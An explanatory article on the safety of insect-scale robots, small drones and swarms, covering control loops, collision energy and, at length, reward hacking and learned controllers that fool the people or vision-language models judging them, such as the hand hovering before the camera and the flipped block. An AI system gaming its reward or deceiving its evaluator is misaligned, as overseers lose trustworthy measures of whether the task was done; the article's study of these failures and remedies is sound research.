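# Safety of insect-scale robots, robot swarms and other small embodied agents

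## Small robots and swarms, and what size changes about safety

Small embodied agents are robots that sense their surroundings, compute a response and move, and that weigh from a few hundredths of a gram to about a kilogram. They include bee-sized flapping-wing robots, palm-sized quadcopters (drones with four rotors), outdoor light-show drones, and the wheeled robots that researchers run by the dozen on laboratory tables. An insect-scale robot has roughly the mass and size of an insect, from well under a gram to a few grams.

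In 1989, "Fast, Cheap and Out of Control" proposed exploring other planets with swarms of robots, some as small as gnats. *Bugbots could achieve big things*, from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), lists uses on Earth, including crop pollination, disaster search and methane leak detection. The safety question is how these machines come to do things nobody intended, and what can stop them.

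### From sensor to motor

Every robot of this kind runs a loop. Its sensors measure quantities such as how fast the body is turning or how far away the floor is. Software combines these readings into an estimate of the robot's position and speed. A program called the controller (or policy) turns sensor readings into motor commands. The motors move the robot, and the sensors measure again.

Light bodies tip over quickly, so the loop has to run fast. Zango and Lan (2026), in *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, a review of drones under 50 g, work through the numbers for the Crazyflie, a 27 g quadcopter that many laboratories use. It must correct its tilt about 500 times a second. A neural network that interprets camera images, on a chip light enough for the drone to lift, delivers only 6 to 18 results a second. So the drone steadies itself 30 to 80 times between one visual result and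 the next. At 2 m/s, a delay of 160 milliseconds means 32 cm of flight on an old picture, and the whole drone is about 9 cm across. Designers therefore split the work: a slow program chooses a speed or direction, and a fast one keeps the machine level. (The fast one can work perfectly while the slow one sends the drone into a wall.)

Engineers can write a controller by hand or train it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score, called the proxy reward, stands in for what the designers want. Since small drones break easily, most training happens in simulation, but Zango and Lan warn that simulators often miss the gusts, vibrations and odd aerodynamics of very small flyers. As a result, a controller that scores well in simulation can still fail in real flight.

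### Swarms and centrally planned fleets

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate mainly by reacting to their neighbours and surroundings, without a central controller. In a centrally planned fleet, one computer calculates the robots' paths, either in advance or as they go. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, give the example of warehouses where a central planner routes hundreds of mobile robots. Their standard example of a swarm is a thousand Kilobots, simple laboratory robots that assembled themselves into formations. In their view, central planning is efficient and easier to verify, but it breaks down when the communication channel fails or is overloaded. A swarm can keep working without the channel, but it loses some efficiency and much of the formal verifiability that industrial certification demands.

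People often call a group of robots a swarm even when one computer controls them all. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation in the United Arab Emirates, argues in a 2026 white paper that the "swarm robots" attracting the most investment are warehouse systems under one computer's control. Drone shows are also centrally controlled. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, describes a show in Hefei, China, where a single computer controlled 22,580 airborne drones at once. According to Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously*, three Chinese companies raised the overall record, which doesn't require control by a single computer, to 33,615 in May 2026.

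The distinction matters for safety because it affects where an investigator should look for the cause of a failure. In a fleet, the obvious places to start are the plan, the planning computer and the radio link. In a swarm, the cause may be an emergent behaviour, a group pattern that isn't written in any single robot's rules, and every robot may be working exactly as programmed.

Many systems combine central and decentralised control. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) describes a fleet of 24 wheeled tabletop robots, each 2 cm across, that perform in groups of about twelve. Each robot has its own decentralised control rule, but a ground station calculates all the rules because the robots lack the computing power. The rules make the fleet a swarm, but a ground station crash would still disable every robot. Zhou and Hunt propose mixing the two kinds of control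 deliberately, with robots following a central plan while conditions allow and switching to local rules when, for example, the radio link drops out. The software that handles the switch can also fail.

### What each size can carry

For each size of machine, it is useful to ask which parts of the control loop are onboard (carried by the robot) and which are offboard (supplied from outside, for instance by an external computer or by motion-capture cameras that track the robot's position).

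In the smallest flying robots, almost everything is offboard. In *Untethered subcentimeter flying robots*, Sui, Yue and colleagues used an external alternating magnetic field to fly a 21 mg rotating-wing robot with a 9.4 mm wingspan. In *Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle*, a Harvard team describes a 90 mg solar-powered robot that took off without a wire under light about three times as strong as the sun's. The team left sensors and control electronics for later tests. The 1.29 g robot in *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) hovered for ten seconds using its own sensors and processor, but its power came from offboard. It still used an external supply in November 2026, when Zewe (2026) described it for MIT News in *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers*. Hsiao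 and colleagues estimate that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 g, roughly doubling the robot's weight.

Nobody has yet put the sensors, computer and energy supply together on one insect-scale flyer. The most agile flying at this scale also depends on laboratory equipment. Hedrick, Gupta and Jayaram (2026), in *Towards insect-like distributed proprioception in actuators and appendages*, note that insect-like manoeuvres depend on offboard sensors such as tracking cameras. Small flyers are becoming tougher. Owens (2026), in *Built to Take a Hit*, reports a butterfly-sized flyer that recovers from collisions and crushing, though it has not yet left the laboratory either.

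Palm-sized drones are much further along. An 18 g quadcopter was already doing its own sensing and computing before the 1.29 g robot flew, and the Crazyflie carries a battery for about seven minutes of flight. But these drones lack spare capacity. Zango and Lan put the Crazyflie's total power at 7 to 10 watts, of which the motors use about 95 per cent. They say all sensing, computing and control must often run on less than a tenth of a watt, and on 0.2 to 0.3 watts at most. The main processor has 192 kB of working memory. An add-on board for running neural networks weighs 4.4 g and shortens the flight by about 22 per cent, from 440 to 340 seconds. Any extra safety sensor or backup processor would also add weight and shorten the flight.

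Drones of this size can stabilise themselves and do simple visual navigation using onboard computing. Dense swarming and reliable avoidance of moving obstacles remain research problems. *SwarmNxt* (2026), which presents a larger drone with more computing power, lists onboard perception and resilient decentralised coordination as unsolved problems for flying swarms in general. Much of the evidence comes from a single product, the Crazyflie. A survey of palm-sized drones in *NanoCockpit* (2026) counts 381 publications using it between 2020 and 2024, compared with 128 for the next most used, the 80 g DJI Tello.

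The type of commercial drone that injured a child at a show in Orlando in 2024 weighs 2.18 pounds (0.99 kg) and measures about 27 cm on each side, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. It stabilises itself and follows a flight path that the operator sends it as a file. Drones of about this weight could carry far more computing power than those tasks need. The size classes in *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) pair vehicles of a kilogram or more with desktop-grade processors, and vehicles of a few tens of grams with simple microcontrollers.

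Wheeled laboratory robots can be simple because they don't have to hold themselves up. The Pogobot, which Loi, Macabre and colleagues built for swarm research (*Pogobot*, 2025), is about 6 cm across and costs around 250 euros. It carries its own battery, processor, light sensors and infrared transmitters, and moves on wheels or by vibrating on toothbrush heads. More than 200 are in daily use in Paris. Other wheeled set-ups do some of the sensing off the robot. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), eight e-pucks, another common research robot, used onboard infrared sensors to avoid collisions in a 3 m by 1 m arena while a camera tracked printed tags. These machines have a major safety advantage over anything that flies because they stand still when their motors are cut. A robot's safe state is the condition it should enter when something fails.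 For a flyer, that usually means hovering or landing, both of which need a working controller.

### What a collision can do

Kinetic energy is half of mass times speed squared. A 1.29 g robot moving at 2 m/s has ½ × 0.00129 kg × (2 m/s)², or about 0.0026 joules. This is a high estimate, since the fastest flight that Hsiao and colleagues measured was 0.68 m/s. For a falling body, ignoring air resistance, the energy on impact is mass times gravity times height. A 0.99 kg show drone that falls 30 m hits the ground with 0.99 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 30 m, or about 290 joules.

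| Machine | Situation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.29 g flapping robot | flying at its fastest measured speed, 0.68 m/s | 0.0003 J |
| 1.29 g flapping robot | flying at 2 m/s | 0.0026 J |
| 1.29 g flapping robot | falling 30 m without air resistance | 0.38 J |
| 27 g palm-sized drone | falling 30 m without air resistance | 7.9 J |
| 0.99 kg show drone | falling 30 m without air resistance | 290 J |

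About 110,000 of the tiny robots, all striking at 2 m/s, would deliver the same energy as the one falling show drone. Part of that gap comes from comparing level flight with a fall. If both machines fell the same 30 m, the energy ratio would equal their mass ratio, about 770 to 1, although air resistance would slow the lighter one far more. Sawyer Fuller, who builds robotic flies at the University of Washington, told the NSF that insect-sized robots are "inherently safe around people" because a crash would not injure anyone. That seems right for one robot hitting skin or clothing, but energy alone does not determine what happens when a wing hits an eye or a robot gets into a machine's air intake.

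Very small robots pose little danger from impact. The most obvious remaining worry is their number, since a fault too small to matter in one robot may matter in ten thousand. Today's large groups consist of show drones and wheeled laboratory robots, so for insect-scale flyers this problem is still a forecast.

Small robots can also enter spaces that ordinary drones can't, which Zango and Lan count among their main attractions, giving collapsed buildings as an example. Hsiao and colleagues mention that rescuers have already sent living cockroaches carrying infrared cameras through earthquake debris in Myanmar. A machine that can search rubble can also get into a ventilation duct or a stranger's flat. That makes privacy a present concern at around 30 g, because the Black Hornet, a military drone of about 33 g, is designed for surveillance. Privacy is less pressing at 1 g for now, because the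 optical sensor on the 1.29 g robot only tracks motion over the ground, though its designers list a compact camera as a future addition.

Small machines also get lost. Operators at Orlando never recovered five one-kilogram drones that probably fell into the lake. If a grower someday flew 10,000 robots of 1.29 g over an orchard and one per cent failed to return each day, they would leave a hundred pieces of electronics in the grass daily, about 130 g in all, and probably nobody would look for them.

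Small robots are also hard to recall when nobody can see them. Even with show drones, the pilot at Orlando judged it safer to let the rest of the show finish than to interrupt it. Laboratory robots avoid the problem by staying close to the operator. The handheld transmitter for Pogobots can send a stop signal to every robot in its beam, but only within about half a metre. Insect-scale flyers currently carry no power supply, so they come down if somebody turns off the lamp or magnetic field that powers them. Fuller hopes that future robots will recharge from sunlight or from radio waves from a Wi-Fi access point. Those robots would have no off switch unless their designers added one.

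### Where things go wrong, and what the evidence covers

There is little accident evidence at insect scale. Hsiao and colleagues note that most insect-scale flyers stay inside a volume less than half a metre on each side, and flights often last only seconds, so the machines have had few chances to hurt anyone or to behave unexpectedly outside a laboratory. They also record little flight data. The processor on the 1.29 g robot has room for 15.6 seconds of data, whereas each drone at Orlando logged its flight on a memory card that investigators could read afterwards.

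Most of the documented failures come from larger robots, and how well their lessons apply to small ones depends on what caused the failure. A badly chosen reward or a wrong file can cause a controller to fail in a robot of any size. But findings about injury, aerodynamics, and any safety method that needs a large processor depend on size.

No such orchard system exists yet, but the example shows where faults can arise. The objective may be wrong from the start. If the proxy reward counts touches on blossoms, a controller can score well by touching the same blossom repeatedly. This is reward hacking, or specification gaming, which means earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. The designers might instead leave the scoring to a judge, which could be a person, a reward model (a trained model that scores behaviour in place of a hand-written formula) or a vision-language model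 (a model that takes images and text and answers in text). A robot that only appears to touch the flower from the camera's angle may then get full marks.

Even if the objective and the judge are both sound, the controller can still fail to keep a robot balanced in a gust. Robots that each fly well alone can block one another at a gap in a hedge. A Byzantine robot, which sends its neighbours false or inconsistent messages because of a fault or an attack, can mislead them. A single wrong map or jammed radio band can stop thousands of robots at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

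Supervision is the last stage, and it has to deal with any problems the earlier stages missed. One person cannot watch ten thousand robots, so part of the supervision is automated through runtime checks, which run while the robot operates and can override its controller. Some of these checks calculate the robot's reachable set, which is all the positions and speeds it could have within a given time, and intervene if that set includes a collision. The calculation needs processor time and memory, which are scarcest on the smallest robots.

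## Robots that earn the reward without doing the task

The documented cases of reward hacking come from simulated robots, a circuit on a laboratory bench and physical robots much larger than an insect. The failures depend little on the robot's size, but some of the remedies do, because they need hours of trials on a machine that survives falling over.

### When a proxy reward is hackable

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J(π) for the return of a controller π, meaning the total reward it collects on average. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two controllers π and π′ for which

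J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The definition only requires that such a switch be possible, so a robot trained on a hackable proxy may still learn to do the task well.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house of three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no cleaning plan scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner, so the proxy is unhackable.

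That holds only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. A controller that acts at random could clean the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten (proxy 0.9, true 1.9). Switching to cleaning just the attic (proxy 1, true 1) would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, so the two-room proxy is hackable as well. Skalse and colleagues prove that proxies are normally hackable in this setting. Across all randomised controllers, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

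A controller's return is the sum, over every situation, of the reward there multiplied by how often the controller visits it. Each controller can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward as a direction in that space. Unless two rewards have the same direction, some small change to the controller raises its return under one and lowers it under the other. Such small changes are possible when the controller can randomise its actions.

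By this standard nearly every robot's reward is hackable, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition as too restrictive. It instead defines reward hacking relative to a reference controller, such as a hand-written one that already flies tolerably. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the reference controller meets, and reward hacking has occurred if training on that proxy yields a controller with a lower true return than the reference. This definition is more useful to an engineer because it depends on whether training made the robot worse than the one she already had. However, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that the two rewards may differ without limit in situations the reference controller never visited, which intensive training may exploit.

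*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three ways a proxy reward can go wrong, which can be illustrated with an imaginary robot that pollinates an orchard. Misweighting means the proxy includes the right factors but gives them the wrong relative weights. For example, the penalty for hard contact is so small that the robot still gains reward overall when it knocks petals off. Ontological misspecification means the proxy measures a different quantity from the intended one, such as touches on blossoms instead of pollen delivered. Scope misspecification means the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. For instance, cameras might score only the three nearest rows while the robot neglects the rest of the orchard.

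The study built nine such proxies across four simulated environments, and training on five of them led to reward hacking. More capable learners, including those with larger neural networks or longer training, often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and sometimes the true reward collapsed suddenly. A gram-scale robot can carry only a small network, which might reduce reward hacking a little, but the designer can train that network on an ordinary computer for as long as they like.

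Sometimes the reward is reasonable and the fault lies in the training environment. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, draw this line in a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, sixteen of which researchers recounted for the first time. A flawed reward calls for a different reward, while a loophole in the environment calls for a bug fix or an explicit rule. The two categories overlap. In one simulated game of hide-and-seek, the arena had no edges, so the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away with it for ever. The researchers stopped them by building outer walls and also by adding a penalty for leaving. (Since people collect such stories because they are surprising, the collection can't show how often training goes wrong.)

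### Paying a robot to get closer

Suppose a small robot hovers 10 metres from a flower and moves one metre per step. The designer gives it 20 points for reaching the flower, which ends the run. An untrained robot would almost never reach the flower by chance, so the designer also gives it 1 point for each metre it moves closer and subtracts nothing when it moves away. Adding rewards like this to speed up learning is called reward shaping.

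Flying straight to the flower earns 10 + 20 = 30 points. Alternating one metre forward and one metre back for 100 steps earns 50, one for each forward step. The proxy therefore ranks a robot that never arrives above one that does, which meets the condition in Skalse and colleagues' definition. A controller that counted its steps could earn even more by shuttling for 90 steps and then flying to the flower, for 45 + 10 + 20 = 75 points.

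In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. So it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the shaping reward and worked out which form is safe. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

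F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full.

If γ = 1 and Φ is minus the distance to the flower, moving from 10 m to 9 m earns −9 − (−10) = +1. Moving back earns −10 − (−9) = −1, so the shuttling robot now earns nothing overall.

| Behaviour over at most 100 steps | +1 for nearer, 0 for retreat | Potential-based shaping |
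|---|---|---|
| Fly straight to the flower | 30 | 30 |
| Shuttle, never arrive | 50 | 0 |
| Shuttle for 90 steps, then arrive | 75 | 30 |

This works because the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, leaving only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, and every controller starts in the same place. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues proved that the best controllers for the shaped task are exactly the best controllers for the original one. Klassen notes in his slides that the same cancellation holds for any controller, so near-optimal controllers stay near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can lead to a worse controller unless the designer knows more about the task.

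With γ = 1, the guarantee holds only if every run eventually reaches a final state, whose potential is zero. Cutting runs off after 100 steps in the flower example violates this condition, because a robot that stops 1 m short of the flower keeps 9 points for the approach. Shaping also preserves the faults of the original reward. In the last row of the table, a robot wastes 90 steps and loses no reward, since 20 points are worth the same early or late. A small penalty for each step would fix that, and Klassen includes one in his worked examples. If "arrival" is defined as coming within 10 cm of the flower, even without touching it, no potential will correct that fault.

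Designers can easily write a shaping reward that looks like a potential but isn't one. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which deals with walking humanoids, contrasts rewarding the value of Φ at each moment with rewarding an improvement in Φ. A robot that earns points for being near a flower can hover beside it and collect them indefinitely. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with the best-known case of bad shaping, which comes from the video game CoastRunners. A boat earned points for hitting targets along a race course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets as they reappeared, never finishing the race, and on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

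*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical robot of the same name, which has four legs, weighs 1.2 kg and learns to walk back and forth across a small arena while an overhead webcam tracks it. Its reward at each step is the distance it moved in the current target direction, and movement the other way counts as negative, so shuffling on the spot earns nothing. The target direction reverses only when the robot has left a circle on the far side, so it can't collect easy reward by hopping over the boundary.

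### The block, the humanoid and the radio

In a simulated Lego task from 2017, a robot arm had to put a red block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching it. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the block. This is ontological misspecification, because the reward used the height of a face to represent being stacked. Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, and it is easy to forget one of these requirements. Designers sometimes ask people to score the robot instead, because recognising a stacked block is much easier than defining one, but a grasping robot once fooled its human judges too.

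The simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips is a less clear-cut case. Simulators for walking robots usually restart a run when the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and keeps the thrashing after a fall from obscuring the good steps before it. Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that they had removed the height limit to see what would happen. The algorithm Batra's group used searched for many different gaits, sorted by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and the group had assumed that a share of zero was impossible. The humanoid fell over at once and propelled itself with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground. An earlier simulated search for gaits had produced a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet.

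These robots arguably did what the researchers asked, because the searches gave credit for variety. In the humanoid case, though, much of the meaning of "walk" had depended on a single line of code about torso height. A small crawling robot might even benefit from an upside-down gait, provided its sensors still pointed in a useful direction.

A program that learns to set training challenges for a robot can itself earn reward without doing its task. Dennis and colleagues (2020) developed a method in which an adversary program sets challenges for two learners, a protagonist and an antagonist. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which is meant to make it find challenges that are hard for the protagonist but that the antagonist shows are possible. In a simulated robot-control task, where the adversary could change the resistance of a joint during a run, it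 appeared to apply stronger forces to the protagonist and make things easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap in scores without teaching the protagonist anything. The study did not establish how the adversary told the two apart, though differences in how they moved may have been enough. Engineers who train a small drone against an adversary that controls gusts could run into the same problem.

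Those four cases happened in simulation, but the evolved radio was a physical circuit. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies a population of designs and keeps the high scorers, to wire up transistors on a board of programmable switches. They wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. To make the task harder, they left out capacitors, which normally set the timing. The score rewarded any output at all, then the right frequency, then steadiness over a two-millisecond sample.

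One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency jumped around. Dharna and colleagues recount that the circuit was a radio receiver. The copper tracks on the board worked as an antenna, and the transistors amplified signals from nearby computers that happened to be steady for two milliseconds at a time. The circuit would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers.

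The board was a stationary bench device, so we can't draw conclusions about flight from it. But it is good evidence that training on real hardware doesn't remove loopholes. A physical laboratory has more loopholes than a simulator, and nobody has compiled a list of them.

### Why physical tasks are hard to specify

A simulator contains only the physics somebody put there, and a controller can exploit any errors. A bug in the physics let one simulated robot hook its legs together and slide along the ground when it was supposed to walk. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying fault is a wrong assumption about the world, and that a bug is only one form this can take. Some developers now train controllers inside a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. That gives a controller more errors to exploit. In a learned copy of the game Doom, a controller found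 movements that made the monsters' fireballs fizzle out, which doesn't work in the real game.

In Lupu and colleagues' work on the Open Ant, one controller exploited inaccuracies in the robot's simulator, and they couldn't reproduce its gait on the physical robot. With a legged robot on the floor, this kind of failure mostly wastes time, but a small flyer would probably crash, and its simulator is likely to be even less accurate.

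Physical machines also change with use. The Open Ant wore holes in its feet, and its builders name overheating as hard to simulate. A reward that covers one run of a few minutes leaves out what the gait does to the motors over a month. This is scope misspecification, because the reward covers too short a time. A reward can also leave out battery charge. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that earns its reward for covering an area while it drains its battery. The Crazyflie has very little charge to waste on a badly weighted reward, since it can fly for only about seven minutes.

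Rules meant to prevent side effects can also deny the reward to successful attempts. *CriticHack* (2026), a study mainly about learned visual judges, tested one such rule on a task in which a robot opens a named drawer. The rule cancelled the reward whenever any other object moved. It failed because successful attempts also nudged the neighbouring drawers. An orchard robot would have the same problem because it would move leaves as it worked.

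A reward can measure the right thing and still penalise small errors too weakly. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall and 69 kg, using a standard formula for matching a commanded speed. When the command is to stand still, the reward is exp(−v²/σ²), where v is the actual speed and σ sets the tolerance. This curve is nearly flat around zero speed. With σ = 0.5 m/s, drifting at 0.02 m/s lowers the reward by less than 0.2 per cent, and drifting at 0.2 m/s still earns 85 per cent of it. If creeping forward makes balancing even slightly easier, the robot can earn more by creeping than by standing still, and Bora's humanoid crept forward on every command to stand. Adding a penalty proportional to speed, which does not flatten out near zero, cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

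That argument doesn't depend on the robot having legs, so it should also apply to hovering. At 0.2 m/s, an insect-scale flyer would cross a typical half-metre test volume in 2.5 seconds.

### Remedies and their limits

Designers can take safety limits out of the reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the program maximises the reward subject to fixed limits, such as a maximum motor current. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports, from earlier work on legged robots, that such limits are easier to understand and tune than penalties because engineers can state them in physical units. It also reports that in the usual methods each limit needs its own learned estimate of how well the robot will stay within it, and training becomes unstable as the number of limits grows.

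Several robots in 2026 papers were trained with constraints. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) sets separate limits on jerky motion for the upper and lower body, and its controller transferred from simulation to a physical Unitree G1 humanoid on varied terrain. *LoComposition* (2026) replaces a long list of weighted rewards with constraints for a four-legged robot's operating limits and an energy term to settle its gait. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) needs constraints because too much current shuts the robot down and landing too hard can break it. Training imposes only the joint limits at first and tightens the rest later, since enforcing everything from the start can stall learning. All of these robots are far larger than an insect, but the constraints use computing power during training, which happens offboard, so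 in principle a gram-scale robot could benefit just as well.

A constraint rules out only the behavior its designer specified, so a controller can satisfy it and still behave unhelpfully. During part of the training on rough ground, Bora removed the penalty on turning the humanoid's waist. The waist then stayed at its 45° limit on every step, which a constraint of "no more than 45°" would have allowed.

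Another standard piece of advice, which Bista gives, is to log measures of the real task separately from the reward, so that a rising reward can't hide failure at the task. This would have caught the flipped block and the circling boat at once. The jammed waist was harder to catch this way, because Bora's log didn't track the waist and every statistic it did track was better while the waist was jammed. The reward was 27.4, against 25.7 for the corrected controller, and the robot fell in 2.8 per cent of runs, against 5.3 per cent.

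Separate measures can also mislead by averaging away a large error. Bora used an automatic test to decide when a leg-lifting exercise should get harder. The test averaged the error over all the joints and the whole motion, and the robot passed every check, with a logged mean error of 0.06 to 0.07 radians against a threshold of 0.25. But the hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by about one radian (59°), and both feet stayed on the floor. Bora's fix is to test the worst error instead of the average, and to check directly that the foot has left the ground. He also suggests counting how often the robot fails a test, since a test it never fails provides no information.

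In another test, Bora pushed many simulated robots at the same moment after a reset, so every push came at the same point in the stride. A push of 0.5 m/s from one side knocked over 88 per cent of the robots, while a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over only 50 per cent. Testing more robots would have made these misleading figures more precise without correcting them. Randomizing the timing of the pushes removed the effect.

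These results come from one simulated humanoid and one author, so they prove only that such errors happen. The controller that jammed the robot's waist was small. A network of the shape Bora describes, with the 253 inputs it had for most of its training, contains about 67,000 adjustable numbers. At one byte each, they would take up about a third of the Crazyflie's working memory.

Varying the robot's mass, motor strength and sensor delay between simulation runs makes exploits earn less reward, because a trick that depends on one exact value stops working. The protection weakens outside the range the designer chose. Bora's humanoid, for example, trained with pushes of up to 0.5 m/s. With random timing, 3 per cent of walking robots fell at that strength, 27 per cent at 1.0 m/s and 47 per cent at 2.0 m/s. Variation also doesn't cover an effect that is missing from every version of the simulator,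 such as an overheating motor.

Some newer methods change the learning algorithm. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes one that screens suspicious experiences before the robot learns from them. When a reward differs noticeably from what the program predicted, the program trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without, and scores both using its existing estimate of what is valuable. It keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

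The researchers tested this on three simulated robots with deliberate faults. One robot received a bonus when its optical-flow sensor failed at high speed, a relevant case because the 1.29 g flapping robot also uses an optical sensor to track its motion. An ordinary learner pursued the bonuses, while the screened learner did about as well as one trained on the true reward. However, the screened learner needs some starting data free of hacks and extra computing for each check. In the main experiments, it could also compare its two copies using the simulator's exact physics, which would not be available on a physical robot.

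Liu and colleagues take a more pessimistic approach, training the controller against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. In five simulated settings, this gave better worst-case results than an older method that only kept the controller close to a reference controller. The guarantee holds only if the new controller stays within situations that the reference controller also visits, so it offers little for a new kind of flyer with no decent reference controller.

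Trials on the physical robot expose simulator exploits quickly, and for simple tasks they can replace simulation altogether. The Open Ant learned to walk from scratch in about an hour with two quite different algorithms. It suits this kind of training because it runs on mains power, sends its data by cable to an external computer, has 3D-printed legs that are easy to replace, and doesn't fall far. Lupu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a Crazyflie drone improved its controller during flight, so learning on hardware is possible at 27 g. But an hour of flying would take that drone about nine battery charges, and a flying robot that tries a bad action falls out of the air. At insect scale, where flights often last a few seconds, an hour of experience would mean hundreds of separate launches.

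## Robots that fool the person or model judging them

Some tasks are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes two ways of teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. In the first, researchers spent two hours writing a reward function, and the resulting flip was inelegant. In the second, one person spent less than an hour comparing about 900 pairs of short video clips and picking the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned a better flip from these choices.

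There is more reason to use a judge with physical robots than with simulated ones. A simulator can report exactly how far a drawer is open, but in a real kitchen somebody has to find a way to measure it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) mentions reward functions that track coloured pixels in part of a camera image to decide whether an object is in place. People can score every attempt instead, but *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes a lot of labour. A vision-language model can score each attempt from a video and one sentence describing the task.

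Training then repeats the same steps: the robot attempts the task, a camera records the attempt, the judge scores the recording, and the learning algorithm changes the controller to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the judge has only the images, a real success and a fake one that look the same on camera earn the same score, and training tends to settle on whichever is easier to produce. If it settles on the fake, this is reward hacking, with the reward coming from a judge instead of a formula.

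The experiments below used simulated robots and tabletop robot arms, all much larger than an insect.

### The hand in front of the camera

In the same 2017 project, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while people judged clips from a single camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues note that this required none of the fine motor skill of a real grasp.

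Christiano, Leike and colleagues report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the robot's interactions with its environment. A reward model learned to predict their choices and scored everything else, so an error that people made on a few clips could affect the score of every later attempt. People also mostly compared pairs of clips for which the reward model's predictions were least certain, so an error in a confident prediction could easily have gone unchecked.

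The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The fix depended on someone noticing the trick and recognizing that the image lacked depth cues.

### Perceived and true success

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model is the only judge. It used 40 manipulation tasks, such as opening drawers, turning taps and picking up cans, in four simulators and on a physical arm. Each controller began with random movements and received only the judge's estimate of its progress, with no true reward or demonstrations.

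The judges included GPT-5, two Gemini models, several reward models built for robotics, and the researchers' own model, SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1 has about 8 billion parameters. For each video frame it writes a short explanation of what has changed and then gives a progress score between −100 and 100.

Controllers trained on SOLE-R1's scores reached at least 50 per cent success on 24 of the 40 tasks. Those trained on GPT-5's scores did so on 7, and those trained on Gemini's on 5.

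To find out why controllers failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared two numbers for each task. Perceived success is the highest progress the judge reported in a run, and true success is the highest true reward the robot achieved in a run, both averaged over runs. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the judge correctly reported little progress, but its scores were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. Most failures were reward hacking when GPT-5 or Gemini was the judge, while most failures with SOLE-R1 were the second kind, which wastes training time but doesn't teach the robot to fake the task.

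The researchers also reviewed 100 runs by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. Three errors recurred with every judge: missing a brief event such as a latch releasing, failing to identify an object's state from an incomplete view, and giving credit for things that usually accompany success, such as a gripper close to a handle. The most common cause with GPT-5 and Gemini, however, was a fourth error, reporting success when the images contradicted it.

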